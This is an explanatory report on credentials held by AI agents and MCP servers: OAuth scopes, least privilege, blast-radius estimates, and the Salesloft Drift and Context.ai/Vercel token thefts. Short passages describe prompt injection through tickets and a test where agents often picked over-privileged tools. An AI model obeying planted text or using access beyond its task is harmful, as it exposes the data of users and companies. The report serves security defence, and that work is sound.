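# Privileged access for AI models in data and SaaS systems, and the risks of letting them act on their own in pipelines

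## What does it mean for a model to hold privileged access?

A language model has privileged access when its output can put credentials to use. A credential is a secret or token that a system requires as proof that the holder may act. Companies connect models to the systems they use for data and daily work, where a model can look up last month's refunds, correct a customer's address, change a line of code or send an email. Much of this work happens in SaaS (software as a service), business software that a provider runs and customers use over the internet. Security staff often reserve the term "privileged access" for administrators' accounts, but with models the ordinary accounts matter too, because one assistant may use half a dozen of them at once.

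An agent is a language model running in a software loop, where it chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find every recent email about an event, summarise them and save the result to a file. That single request triggers an email search, retrieval and a write to disk.

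Many agents now find and call their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Programs called MCP servers offer these tools, which can query databases or call APIs (the interfaces through which programs send requests to services), according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, a fourfold rise within the year. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. Neither figure measures how many agents are in use, since a published tool may have no users and automated builds can download the same kit repeatedly.

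### The model writes and a program acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." When a model appears to act, a program is reading its output, running the action specified there, and returning the result to the model, in a loop.

The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. If the model's output includes a tool call (a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs), the program runs the operation and sends the result back as text. The model then produces either another tool call, which repeats the loop, or a final answer, which ends it. In its documentation for Gemini models, Google also makes the application responsible for running the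 operation. For web search and a few other tools, however, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers instead of leaving it to the customer's program.

The program that runs the model's tool calls holds the credential. When the model requests a search of the ticket system, the program or an MCP server attaches the key, and the model receives only the tool's description and the search results. So "the model has access" means that the model picks the action and another component has the power to perform it. Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes", but somebody still has to build the part that decides whether the proposal may go ahead. The basic tool-calling loop doesn't include that part, and a program that runs every tool call in effect leaves the decision to the model.

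The separation can also fail. Some agents can run commands on a computer, and developers often leave keys in files or settings on that computer. Such an agent can come across credentials that nobody meant it to use.

### Keys, tokens and who issues them

People often confuse authentication with authorisation. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the source of much of the field's vocabulary, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting access to certain information. A bank clerk authenticates a customer by checking a passport, but whether that customer may draw on a particular account is a matter of authorisation.

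An API key is the simplest credential, a long string that a service issues and a program sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use it. Surapani and colleagues note that the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one that presents the same key.

An OAuth token lets one application use another on someone's behalf without that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard still in force, describes the practice it replaced. People gave their passwords to outside applications, which stored them and gained far more access than they needed. People could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. Under OAuth, the user signs in to the service itself and approves the application there. The service's authorisation server then issues an access token with a scope and a lifetime.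 The scope is a label for the kinds of operation the token permits, such as reading files. OAuth defines no scopes itself, so each service defines its own.

Access tokens are short-lived, so that a leaked one soon stops working. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens so that the user does not have to approve the application again every hour. The refresh token lasts longer than the access tokens, and the application keeps its access for as long as the refresh token works.

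Programs can also have their own accounts, called service accounts. These are one type of non-human identity, which is any account or credential that software uses.

### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an account manager asks the company's AI assistant to summarise a customer's complaints from this quarter and draft a reply.

1. The employee signs in. The company's identity provider, the service that checks staff logins, issues a session token to the employee's browser. It establishes who is asking. It would also open the employee's calendar, payslips and everything else behind the same login.
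2. The assistant's program sends the request and the list of tools to the company that runs the model, along with an API key that the model provider issued to the employer. The key has no bearing on the customer's data, but it would pay for any other use of the provider's models on the employer's account.
3. The model's first output is a tool call for a ticket search under the customer's name. An MCP server runs the search with an API key that an administrator created in the ticket system for the assistant's service account. The task needs one customer's tickets. The key opens every customer's, and its holder could edit, close or delete them.
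4. The tickets come back as text, and the next tool call is for the customer's record. For this the program presents an OAuth access token from the customer-records service. The employee clicked "allow" weeks ago, and a refresh token has kept the access alive since. The scope covers reading and writing, so the same token would permit a change to the customer's credit limit, or a copy of every record that the employee can see.
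5. A third tool call creates the draft. The mail provider issued this OAuth token, again with the employee's approval, and its scope includes sending. A scope of that sort, Surapani and colleagues point out, does not encode the task, the recipient or the limits of the content. It would serve equally well for a message to a competitor.
6. The model produces a closing message with no tool call in it, and the loop ends. The employee corrects the draft and sends it. None of the credentials lapses because the task is over.

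The third step may involve one more credential, because an MCP server that agents reach over the web can require a token before it accepts a call. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires such a server to accept only tokens meant for itself and forbids it from passing them on. The server therefore needs a separate credential for the ticket system behind it, and a token for one server should be useless at another. But authorisation is optional in the protocol. A server that runs on the user's machine takes its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts.

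### Whose authority the agent uses

The assistant used its own authority in step 3 and the employee's in steps 4 and 5. Microsoft makes the same distinction in Entra, its identity service. Some agents act for a signed-in user with delegated permissions, while autonomous agents run in the background under their own identity, for instance to watch network logs. Microsoft requires an administrator to consent to the autonomous agents' permissions. It also allows a hybrid, in which an agent has a user account created specially for it.

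An agent with delegated authority can do no more than the person it acts for, though that may be a lot if the person is a finance director. Giving the agent its own service account lets an administrator fit the permissions to the agent's job and revoke them without locking a person out. The drawback is that every request reaches the service from the same account, whoever is asking. For example, a ticket system might hide legal disputes from account managers, but an assistant whose service account can read those disputes could include them in a summary for an account manager. The assistant's program could check the employee's rights first, but the ticket system cannot, because it receives only the service account's identity.

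A pipeline is a series of automated steps started by an event or a schedule. An agent in a pipeline usually has no signed-in user to act for, so it runs under its own identity or uses a token that someone stored earlier.

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in a chain. The human user is at the top, and their request is the source of legitimate authority. Next is the deployer, the organisation that picks the model and tools, sets the rules and supplies the credentials. Below the deployer are the main agent, any sub-agents it delegates work to, and finally the tool. Authority should shrink at each step down the chain. For example, a sub-agent that summarises tickets doesn't need permission to delete them. In practice, the main agent passes on only part of the context, and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running program instead of the user. The ticket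 system then receives a valid request that is no longer connected to anything the user asked for.

### Effective authority

A list of credentials is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, offer a more exact account. A permission is a pair of an operation and a resource, such as (read, tickets of customer 412). A grant is a decision that confers one or more permissions, and a credential is what lets someone exercise them. The agent's effective authority at time *t* is then the set

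*E*(*t*) = {(*o*, *r*) : the agent can bring about operation *o* on resource *r* at time *t*},

and it includes whatever the agent can do indirectly, through any credential or tool server within its reach.

If *N* is the set of pairs the task needs, the excess is the set of pairs in *E*(*t*) that are not in *N*. Suppose the company in the example has 2,000 customers and treats each customer's tickets as one resource. The ticket key permits four operations (read, edit, close, delete) on each resource, which makes 8,000 pairs, of which the task needed one.

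Parkinson and colleagues give an example from real software. A coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older type of access token that has broad repository scope. This gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in all of the user's repositories. If the user only wants a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs just two read tools. A narrower token is available and would be enough for this task. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository.

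The harm a model can do depends on which pairs the set contains, not on how many. A single pair that allows deleting a database can do more harm than thousands that allow reading public pages. Pairs that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together, such as permission to read private records and permission to send email outside the company. The set also changes over time. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, with no new code or approval. MCP also defines a way to widen access during a session. When a token lacks a scope, the client can request a new token that covers the old scopes plus the missing one.

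### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder worded it, is that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in *Principles*, a computer security course page by Levchenko, 2017). For example, a program that prints payslips must read the salary file but does not need to change it. If the program has read-only access, a bug that makes it write nonsense cannot damage the file. Saltzer and Schroeder had accidents and errors in mind as much as attackers.

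On the same page they ask for a check on every access to every object, and for scepticism about any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. OAuth is partly such a design. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the standard's successor, counts it as an advantage that a service can evaluate its policies once, when it creates the token, and then only validate the token. This matters little for an application that does one thing, but it means that someone decides what an agent may do before anyone knows what its task will be.

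The main difficulty with applying the 1975 rule of least privilege to agents is that "the job" is not settled when an administrator issues the credential. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps, whose developers can choose permissions in advance because each app does a fixed set of things. An agent's job depends on the instruction it receives. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting service, it should have permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it needs different permissions.

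The other classical idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to overwrite that file, but the operating system let the write through because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing data.

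Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. Tymshare first let programs switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. Users could then give the compiler write access only to files they already had the right to write.

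The assistant that shows an account manager the hidden legal disputes is a confused deputy in this sense, though nobody in that example meant any harm. The compiler took only a file name from its user, but the assistant also reads tickets that outsiders wrote, and a model can treat a sentence in a ticket as an instruction. The assistant may therefore end up serving someone who has no account at the company.

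### Three ways to come to harm

Anyone who steals an agent's API key or ordinary access token can use it without the model. The thief gets every permission the credential carries, including those the agent never used. Short lifetimes and quick revocation limit the damage.

An attacker may mislead the model, usually by planting text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Expiry dates and protection against theft do little here, because the credential is not stolen and the service receives well-formed requests from the expected account. A company also cannot rely on the model to detect every injection. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a safeguard that refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests still leaves 1 per cent for an attacker to exploit, and an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

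The model may also make mistakes without any attacker involved. It may interpret an instruction to tidy up duplicate tickets too broadly, or use a more powerful tool than the work requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have sufficed. Six of the agents chose the over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases. The test measured which tools the agents chose, not whether they caused damage, and a needlessly powerful tool often does the job without incident. Still, an agent with a permission it does not need may well use it.

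## Why do models get more access than their tasks need?

An agent can only pick a needlessly powerful tool if somebody has supplied one. Sometimes broad access is necessary, because an assistant that answers questions about any customer must be able to read about every customer. But some excess access comes from the way services bundle permissions, so that an administrator who wants to allow one operation has to allow twenty. Better bundling could remove that excess without making the assistant less useful.

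Both problems predate language models. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study that found nearly all of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. An unused permission can still be necessary, since an administrator who needs permission to restore backups may go a year without using it. But surplus permissions cause no trouble day to day, so people have little reason to look for them.

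### The GitHub token in numbers

Parkinson and colleagues' October 2026 paper describes a coding assistant whose older type of GitHub token gives it far more access than it needs for a simple task. In their worked example, the user can reach 50 repositories. With about 40 tools available in each, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository (40 × 50). Summarising one repository's issues takes only 2 of these, or 0.1 per cent. The task requires no write access, but 16 of the tools can write, so the assistant could make changes through 800 of the combinations (16 × 50).

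Narrower grants would leave much less over:

| What the grant permits | Pairs opened | Pairs the summary does not need |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 tools in 50 repositories | 2,000 | 1,998 |
| The 24 tools that do not write, in 50 repositories | 1,200 | 1,198 |
| The two issue-reading tools in 50 repositories | 100 | 98 |
| The 24 tools that do not write, in one repository | 24 | 22 |
| The two issue-reading tools in one repository | 2 | 0 |

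The assistant needs the 100 pairs in the third row if the user might ask about any repository, because a token issued in advance has to cover the two tools in all 50. It doesn't need the other 1,900 pairs for any summary, but it has them because the older token can't be limited to reading or to particular repositories.

With *n* repositories, the task needs 2/(40*n*) of the access granted, so the share falls as the user's own access grows. The same request needs 1 per cent of the access for someone with five repositories and 0.01 per cent for a senior engineer with 500.

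### Nobody knows the next task

An agent's job changes with each instruction it receives. If *N*₁, *N*₂, …, *N*ₖ are the sets of pairs that its possible tasks require, a fixed grant that never blocks any of them must contain the whole union

*N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₖ.

An assistant that holds the combined permissions for all its tasks has excess access during any task that doesn't use all of them. The more varied its work, the more permissions it accumulates, even if each task needs no more access than before. An administrator who cannot list the tasks has to guess which permissions to grant, and has reason to err toward granting more, because users complain the same day about a missing permission but usually don't complain about an extra one.

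A single task can also come to require more access while the agent works. An agent fixing a failing build may discover that the fault lies in a shared library in another repository. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, acknowledges in its account of the protocol's July 2026 revision that tasks may run for a long time across several systems and require more privileges as new information turns up.

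Search over company data needs broad access because the answer to a question may be spread across many records. If a sales director asks which customers complained about late deliveries, the search has to cover every customer's tickets. Many search systems also build an index before anyone asks a question, using an account that can read every document in the collection. An index limited to documents people had already asked for would be of little use.

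However, the search account does not need to edit or delete anything. Employees also do not all need results from every document, since the system can check each employee's own rights before it passes a result to the model. That check works only if the permissions on the documents are correct. A salary spreadsheet in a folder that someone once opened to all staff may go unnoticed for years because nobody knows where it is, but a search assistant can find it in seconds without breaking any rule.

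### Scopes name a kind of operation

Many business services express permissions as OAuth scopes. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that scopes are the wrong tool for agents, however finely a service divides them. They distinguish an operator, such as "transfer money", from an operation, which also includes particular values, or operands, as in "transfer $100 to Bob". With scopes, a user who wants that one payment can only grant the agent permission to make transfers. The bank never learns that the user intended only one transfer, of $100 to Bob.

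Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why a bank cannot fully fix this with a narrower scope, such as transfers of up to $500. First, the bank would need a separate scope for every combination of recipient, amount and account, which would be an enormous number. Second, amounts are continuous, so the bank has to group them into ranges, and any range wide enough to be convenient includes payments the user did not ask for. Third, some values do not exist yet when the user gives consent. If the task is to pay a quarter of the balance at one bank from an account at another, nobody can write the amount into a scope until the agent has looked up the balance.

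The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets an OAuth request carry specific values, including an amount and a recipient. But the user ends up having to approve each set of values at every step. Sharma and colleagues expect that people faced with a stream of low-level tool calls will switch on automatic approval, which makes the precision pointless.

To illustrate the gap, they simulated malicious calls that kept the permitted operator but changed the recipient or the amount. Authorisation by operator let every call through, which was inevitable because it doesn't check either detail. The simulation doesn't measure how often agents make such calls.

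The argument is strongest for payments and messages, where the danger lies in specific values, such as the amount paid. It is weaker for data that divides into a manageable number of lasting containers. GitHub's newer tokens can be limited to individual repositories, and choosing one of 50 repositories is far easier than foreseeing every possible payment. A $500 limit does not enforce the user's instruction to pay $100, but it is still worth having because it caps the loss. Sharma and colleagues treat such limits as a separate layer and propose replacing scopes with a check of each call against the task.

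The mismatch gets worse when agents delegate. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) finds that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but cannot follow a chain of steps, and does not map scopes to what an agent can do. A main agent that assigns a sub-agent to read one ticket may have no narrower credential to give it than its own token.

### Consent comes once and scopes accumulate

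Users generally approve an agent's access when they connect it to a service, before the agent has done any work there. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Best Practices* directs the client, the part of the agent's program that talks to the MCP server, to request every scope the server lists as supported if the server does not specify which ones a request needs. According to the guidance, a general-purpose client usually has too little information about a service to choose among its scopes. Requesting them all leaves the choice to the user and the authorisation server, and avoids repeated prompts.

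The user can then refuse scopes that look excessive, but the consent screen appears when the user wants to get on with something else, and the user may be no better placed than the client to judge which scopes the task needs. The same guidance warns that people abandon consent screens with long lists of scopes, and it lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake by server developers. When developers make that mistake and a client follows the fallback rule, a user who clicks "allow" gives the agent every scope the server publishes.

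An agent that starts with few scopes can still end up with more than its current task needs. Each time a client requests a missing scope, it also requests the ones it already had, so its access grows with each new kind of work, and nothing in this procedure removes old scopes. For example, an agent that reads customer records at nine o'clock and needs to send email at ten can do both for as long as the token works, even if no later task involves customer records.

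Accumulating scopes can save a client from repeated authorisation requests. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes what happened when the company, which makes software for connecting APIs, followed the advice to have its server name only the scope that the current operation needed. The client did not keep the scopes it already had, so it entered an endless loop of authorisation requests. A client that drops its read permission to gain a write permission must ask again as soon as it needs to read.

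According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of MCP clarifies that clients should preserve the scopes they requested earlier. This prevents this sort of loop, but it also steadily widens the access a token grants. The revision also documents how clients can ask for refresh tokens, which can keep a forgotten agent's access active.

### One server for many tools and callers

An MCP server often offers several tools and runs them all with the same credential, which must have enough access for the most powerful tool. If a ticket server has one tool for reading tickets and another for deleting them, its credential must permit deletion even if the assistant only reads. Hiding the delete tool from the model limits what the model can request but doesn't reduce the credential's access. *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, from Trend Micro, a company that sells security software,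 points out that credentials set on the server come without role-based access control, which gives people different rights depending on their jobs.

Different callers, as well as different tools, can end up sharing the same access. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness it calls caller identity confusion. A user authorises an MCP server to reach a service, and the server remembers the authorisation. When another agent or program later calls the same server, the server does not check who is calling and carries out the request under the first user's authorisation, so the new caller does not need to steal a credential.

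Huang and colleagues trace the weakness to the model's position between the user and the server. In a conventional application, the program the user signs in to can pass the user's identity along with every request. A language model is often an outside service that keeps no record of earlier exchanges, and a server cannot rely on it to identify the user. Developers therefore tend to let the user authorise the server directly, once, and store that authorisation. MCP does not require them to reuse it for every caller, but it also does not specify how widely a stored authorisation should apply.

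Huang and colleagues built a program that traces a server's code from each incoming tool call to any sensitive operation, such as reading a file, and looks for a check on the caller along the way. Where the code was ambiguous, they ran the tool to see whether the call succeeded. Of 6,137 MCP servers, 2,846 (46.4 per cent) either had no authorisation check or stored an authorisation and reused it across calls. Among servers for software developers, the share was 52 per cent.

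These figures measure how often a pattern appears in code, and the danger depends on where the server runs. An outsider can exploit the pattern only if they can reach a server that a legitimate user has already authorised. On a laptop where one person's assistant is the only caller, there may be no other caller to mistake for that person. Separately, the researchers checked 87 popular MCP projects and found 8 with authentication flaws that could let an outsider run commands on the server. Those flaws are much more serious than a missing check, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

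Servers that agents reach over the internet are more exposed. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55 per cent) offered their tools without authentication. Most of a random sample of these open servers were tests and demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer-records system, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

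Zhou and colleagues also tested the login process on 119 servers that use OAuth. Every server had at least one flaw, and many of the 325 flaws found could lead to leaked data or account takeover. The most widespread flaws, on 96.6 per cent of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program register with the login system without an administrator's help. Some servers registered unknown programs with too few checks.

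The 119 servers are not a random sample. The researchers started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because they could test those largely automatically. They then removed duplicates, servers that failed to respond properly, and 316 that they could not access because of strict corporate controls. The flaw rates therefore describe servers that an outsider could sign up to, not the better-guarded company servers. Login flaws let strangers use the access an agent already has, but do not broaden it.

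### Fixed keys are the easiest to set up

OAuth requires the service to support it and the developer of the MCP server to handle sign-in, consent and separate tokens for different users. With an API key, the user copies a string from a settings page into a file. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, notes that many services people want to connect do not offer OAuth, so MCP tools ask for long-term keys instead. Trail of Bits found that the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database took their credentials from start-up commands or environment settings, which often come from a configuration file.

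Commercial products also rely on such credentials. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* reports that customers who connect Microsoft Security Copilot to other security products must provide passwords, API keys or OAuth client secrets, which Microsoft stores on its servers. Okta sells identity management, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The most widely repeated figures on MCP credentials come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which reports that 88 per cent of MCP servers require credentials, 53 per cent rely on fixed API keys or access tokens, and 8.5 per cent use OAuth. Astrix, which published the study in October 2025, sells credential management for agents and released a tool for the problem alongside the report.

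Skverer collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and found that about 30 per cent did not contain a real MCP server, so the sample is roughly 3,600 servers rather than the 5,205 usually cited. The study used a language model to classify the credentials mentioned in each project's README, the introductory file, and did not examine the code. The model could not determine the credential type for 26.4 per cent of servers. Even if all of those used OAuth, its share would be about 35 per cent, still well below that of fixed credentials.

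Skverer also tried to find out which tools can write and which can only read, but the model could not classify them reliably from the README files. The study therefore shows that fixed credentials are common, but not how much they permit. How long a credential lasts does not determine its scope, since a key that never expires may give access to a single public dataset and a short-lived OAuth token may give access to a whole mailbox.

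OAuth was much more common among the live remote servers that Zhou and colleagues counted than in Skverer's sample. Of those servers, 30.45 per cent used OAuth and 29 per cent used fixed keys and tokens. Progress over time may explain part of the difference, but Skverer also sampled published code, much of which people run on their own machines with their own keys. A server that many people use over the internet needs a proper sign-in more.

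GitGuardian, which sells tools that scan for exposed credentials, reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub during 2025 in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). Of these, 2,117 (8.8 per cent) still worked when GitGuardian found them. Secrets end up there partly because people follow popular setup guides and put the key straight into the configuration file, then publish the file with the rest of their project.

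GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub that year, and less than 0.1 per cent of them were in MCP files. About a third of the working secrets in MCP files were for three services that search or read the web, where a thief could mainly run up a bill. Another 14 per cent, or about 300, were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which could give a stranger the same rights in the database as the agent.

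Sometimes nobody sets up a credential for the agent, so it uses those already on the computer. For coding agents, *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists a GitHub token, a cloud provider login and a key for publishing software packages, all of which a developer may have collected over years for other purposes. The paper also quotes the Astrix and GitGuardian figures, but only as background, so it adds no new evidence for them.

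### The case for broad grants

People give agents broad access partly because it is hard to predict what a task will need, not just out of carelessness. The prediction may allow too much or too little, and a narrow grant fails as soon as the work goes beyond it. A person who has to issue a new token each time this happens may reasonably decide that doing the work by hand would be quicker.

Asking for permission as the need arises also burdens users. Sharma and colleagues tested their system on 100 legitimate tasks, 44 of which required at least three tool calls, including 26 that required at least five. If a user had to approve every call, those 44 tasks alone would require at least 184 confirmations, some for intermediate values that the user never specified and can't easily judge.

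People may stop reading permission prompts after seeing enough of them. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been sensible, so the figure does not prove inattention. But if users approve nearly everything, a narrow grant with prompts can interrupt them far more often than a broad grant and still give the model about as much access.

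However, broad access postpones some of the inconvenience to a worse time, such as when a token may have leaked. Model Context Protocol's guidance points out that revoking a token with every permission interrupts all the work that depends on it. A company that suspects a leak has to choose between stopping all that work at once and leaving the token active while it investigates.

The argument for broad access also applies only to permissions that somebody is likely to use. A team whose assistant only summarises issues can give up the token's 800 writing pairs without causing any extra prompts. If the assistant also fixes builds, the team will need some of those pairs on some days, and it cannot tell in advance which ones.

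## How far does the damage spread when a model's credentials are stolen?

A thief who copies an agent's token may get into systems that the token does not open, because the company data it does open often contains passwords and keys. A credential's blast radius is everything that someone could read, change or destroy by misusing it, including anything they can reach with other credentials found in that data.

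Let *D*(*c*) be the pairs of operation and resource that credential *c* permits, and let *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₘ be the other working credentials that its holder can find in the data it opens. The blast radius of *c* is then

*B*(*c*) = *D*(*c*) ∪ *B*(*c*₁) ∪ *B*(*c*₂) ∪ … ∪ *B*(*c*ₘ).

Each *B* on the right follows the same rule, so the calculation continues until it finds no new credentials. An administrator can work out *D*(*c*) from the token's settings. The rest is much harder to know because it depends on what people have pasted into tickets, documents and emails over the years.

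### A hundred credentials from one token

Suppose a company gives its support assistant a token that can read 100,000 tickets, and one ticket in 1,000 contains a password or key that still works, perhaps because a customer pasted it in while asking for help. Anyone who steals the token can collect 100 more credentials. If the company had limited the token to the 2,000 most recent tickets, the thief would find two at the same rate.

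Two is only an average. At one secret per 1,000 tickets, a set of 2,000 has about a 14 per cent chance (0.999²⁰⁰⁰) of containing none, and an unlucky company might have five. The estimate also assumes that live secrets are as common in new tickets as in old ones, but they are probably more common in new ones because people have had less time to change the passwords. If one recent ticket in 200 contained a live secret, the narrower token would expose ten credentials, still only a tenth of the original number.

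The damage also depends on how many of the exposed secrets still work. Only 8.8 per cent of the secrets that GitGuardian found in public MCP configuration files did. If the invented company's tickets had one secret per 1,000, working or not, and the same share worked, the thief would get about nine usable credentials instead of 100. The share may be different for tickets than for public code, but a company that changes exposed passwords promptly can limit the damage without changing the token.

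The stolen credentials may open data that contains others. If every two credentials expose one new working credential on average, the original 100 lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, bringing the total to 200. With the narrower token, the total is four. If each credential exposes at least one new one on average, the spread continues until the thief runs out of new systems to enter.

These totals count all credentials equally, but some would do more damage than others if stolen. One of the two secrets in the recent tickets might belong to a database administrator, while most of the 100 might only give access to empty trial accounts. Limiting the token makes an attacker less likely to find a damaging credential, but can't rule it out.

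### What happens when a vendor holds everyone's tokens

Many companies connect a vendor's AI assistant to their business software instead of running their own. The vendor stores the access tokens so that the assistant can work when the employees who approved it are away. A thief who breaks into the vendor may get every customer's tokens at once.

If 500 companies like the invented one used the same vendor, one break-in could expose 50 million tickets and yield 50,000 more credentials. With the limit of 2,000 tickets per customer, it would yield 1,000 credentials. This could happen even if none of the 500 companies made a mistake with its own passwords or computers. Storing tokens together might make a theft less likely, since a specialist vendor may well protect them better than most of its customers could. But a theft would affect every customer whose tokens the thief could reach.

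### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Salesloft sells Drift, a chatbot that companies can connect to their own systems. Many connected it to Salesforce, a SaaS product that stores customer records. In August 2025, thieves used Drift's OAuth tokens to copy data from those companies' Salesforce accounts.

The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to *The Salesloft Drift OAuth Supply-Chain Attack* (Harika, 2025), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance. In August they entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the refresh tokens that maintained its connections to customers' systems.

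Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the thefts from Salesforce began as early as 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August. The thieves exported large volumes of data, including users' details, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. Like the thief who searches the tickets in the invented example, they then searched this data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's investigators concluded that the campaign's main purpose was to collect credentials.

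On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. This stopped the thieves from using the tokens but did not disable any passwords or keys in the data they had already copied. Larsen and colleagues therefore told affected companies to search their own Salesforce records for secrets and replace any they found.

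More damage came to light after the revocation. When Google published its report on 26 August, Salesloft was saying that the campaign had affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce. Two days later Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email. They had used these on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts in Google Workspace, Google's mail, calendar and documents package for organisations. Google revoked the email tokens, switched off the connection between Drift and Workspace, and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

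Google confirmed the misuse of the email tokens 19 days after the first known case. Until then, a customer who had read the first report and had no Salesforce connection would have had reason to think the incident didn't affect them.

The email tokens also show that a token's limits can hold during a theft. The tokens opened only the accounts that someone had specifically set up to work with Drift, so the thieves could not use them to reach anyone else's mail at the same company. But Harika writes that Drift had far more access to Salesforce than a chatbot needs, and the thieves got all of it.

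Harika puts the number of affected organisations at more than 700, including banks, technology companies, healthcare providers and government agencies. The figure covers organisations whose data the thieves could take. Counting the live secrets in that data, and the later break-ins that used them, would better measure how far the damage spread. But this is much harder, because a company that finds an intruder with a valid password may never learn where the password came from.

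The article also says that the attack exposed no human credentials. The thieves did get in with Drift's tokens rather than anyone's password, but Google saw them search the stolen records for passwords afterward, which doesn't fit the article's claim.

### Context.ai and Vercel

At Drift, the thieves used many tokens to enter many companies. In the Vercel breach of April 2026, attackers used a single employee's token to get from one company into another, and from there to the second company's customers. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* therefore calls it a double supply chain attack.

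In June 2025, the AI company Context.ai released AI Office Suite, whose agents helped people build documents, presentations and spreadsheets. The agents could also act in a user's other applications if the user allowed it. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

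Around February 2026, malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer and stole login details. In March, an intruder entered the company's cloud environment. Context.ai detected the intrusion, hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. It learned only in April, from information from Vercel and its own further investigation, that the intruder had probably also copied some users' OAuth tokens.

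Shutting down a server does not cancel tokens that somebody has already copied from it. The intruder used a copied token to take over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder went from there into the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems. These systems contained customers' environment variables, which are start-up settings that often include database passwords and API keys. The intruder decrypted some of these variables.

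Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) dates the original compromise to February 2026, about two months before Vercel disclosed the breach. It first gave the date as June 2024, 22 months before the disclosure, but Trend Micro corrected this on 21 April, citing new information from Context.ai. Trend Micro also withdrew its earlier suggestion that the breach had exposed customers' secrets across the whole platform.

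Vercel announced the breach on 19 April 2026 and described the affected customers as a limited subset. Over the following days, it reported that a wider search of its logs had found a small number of additional accounts that the intruder had compromised. The search also found a few customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise that did not seem to have started at Vercel. The company closed the incident on 16 October.

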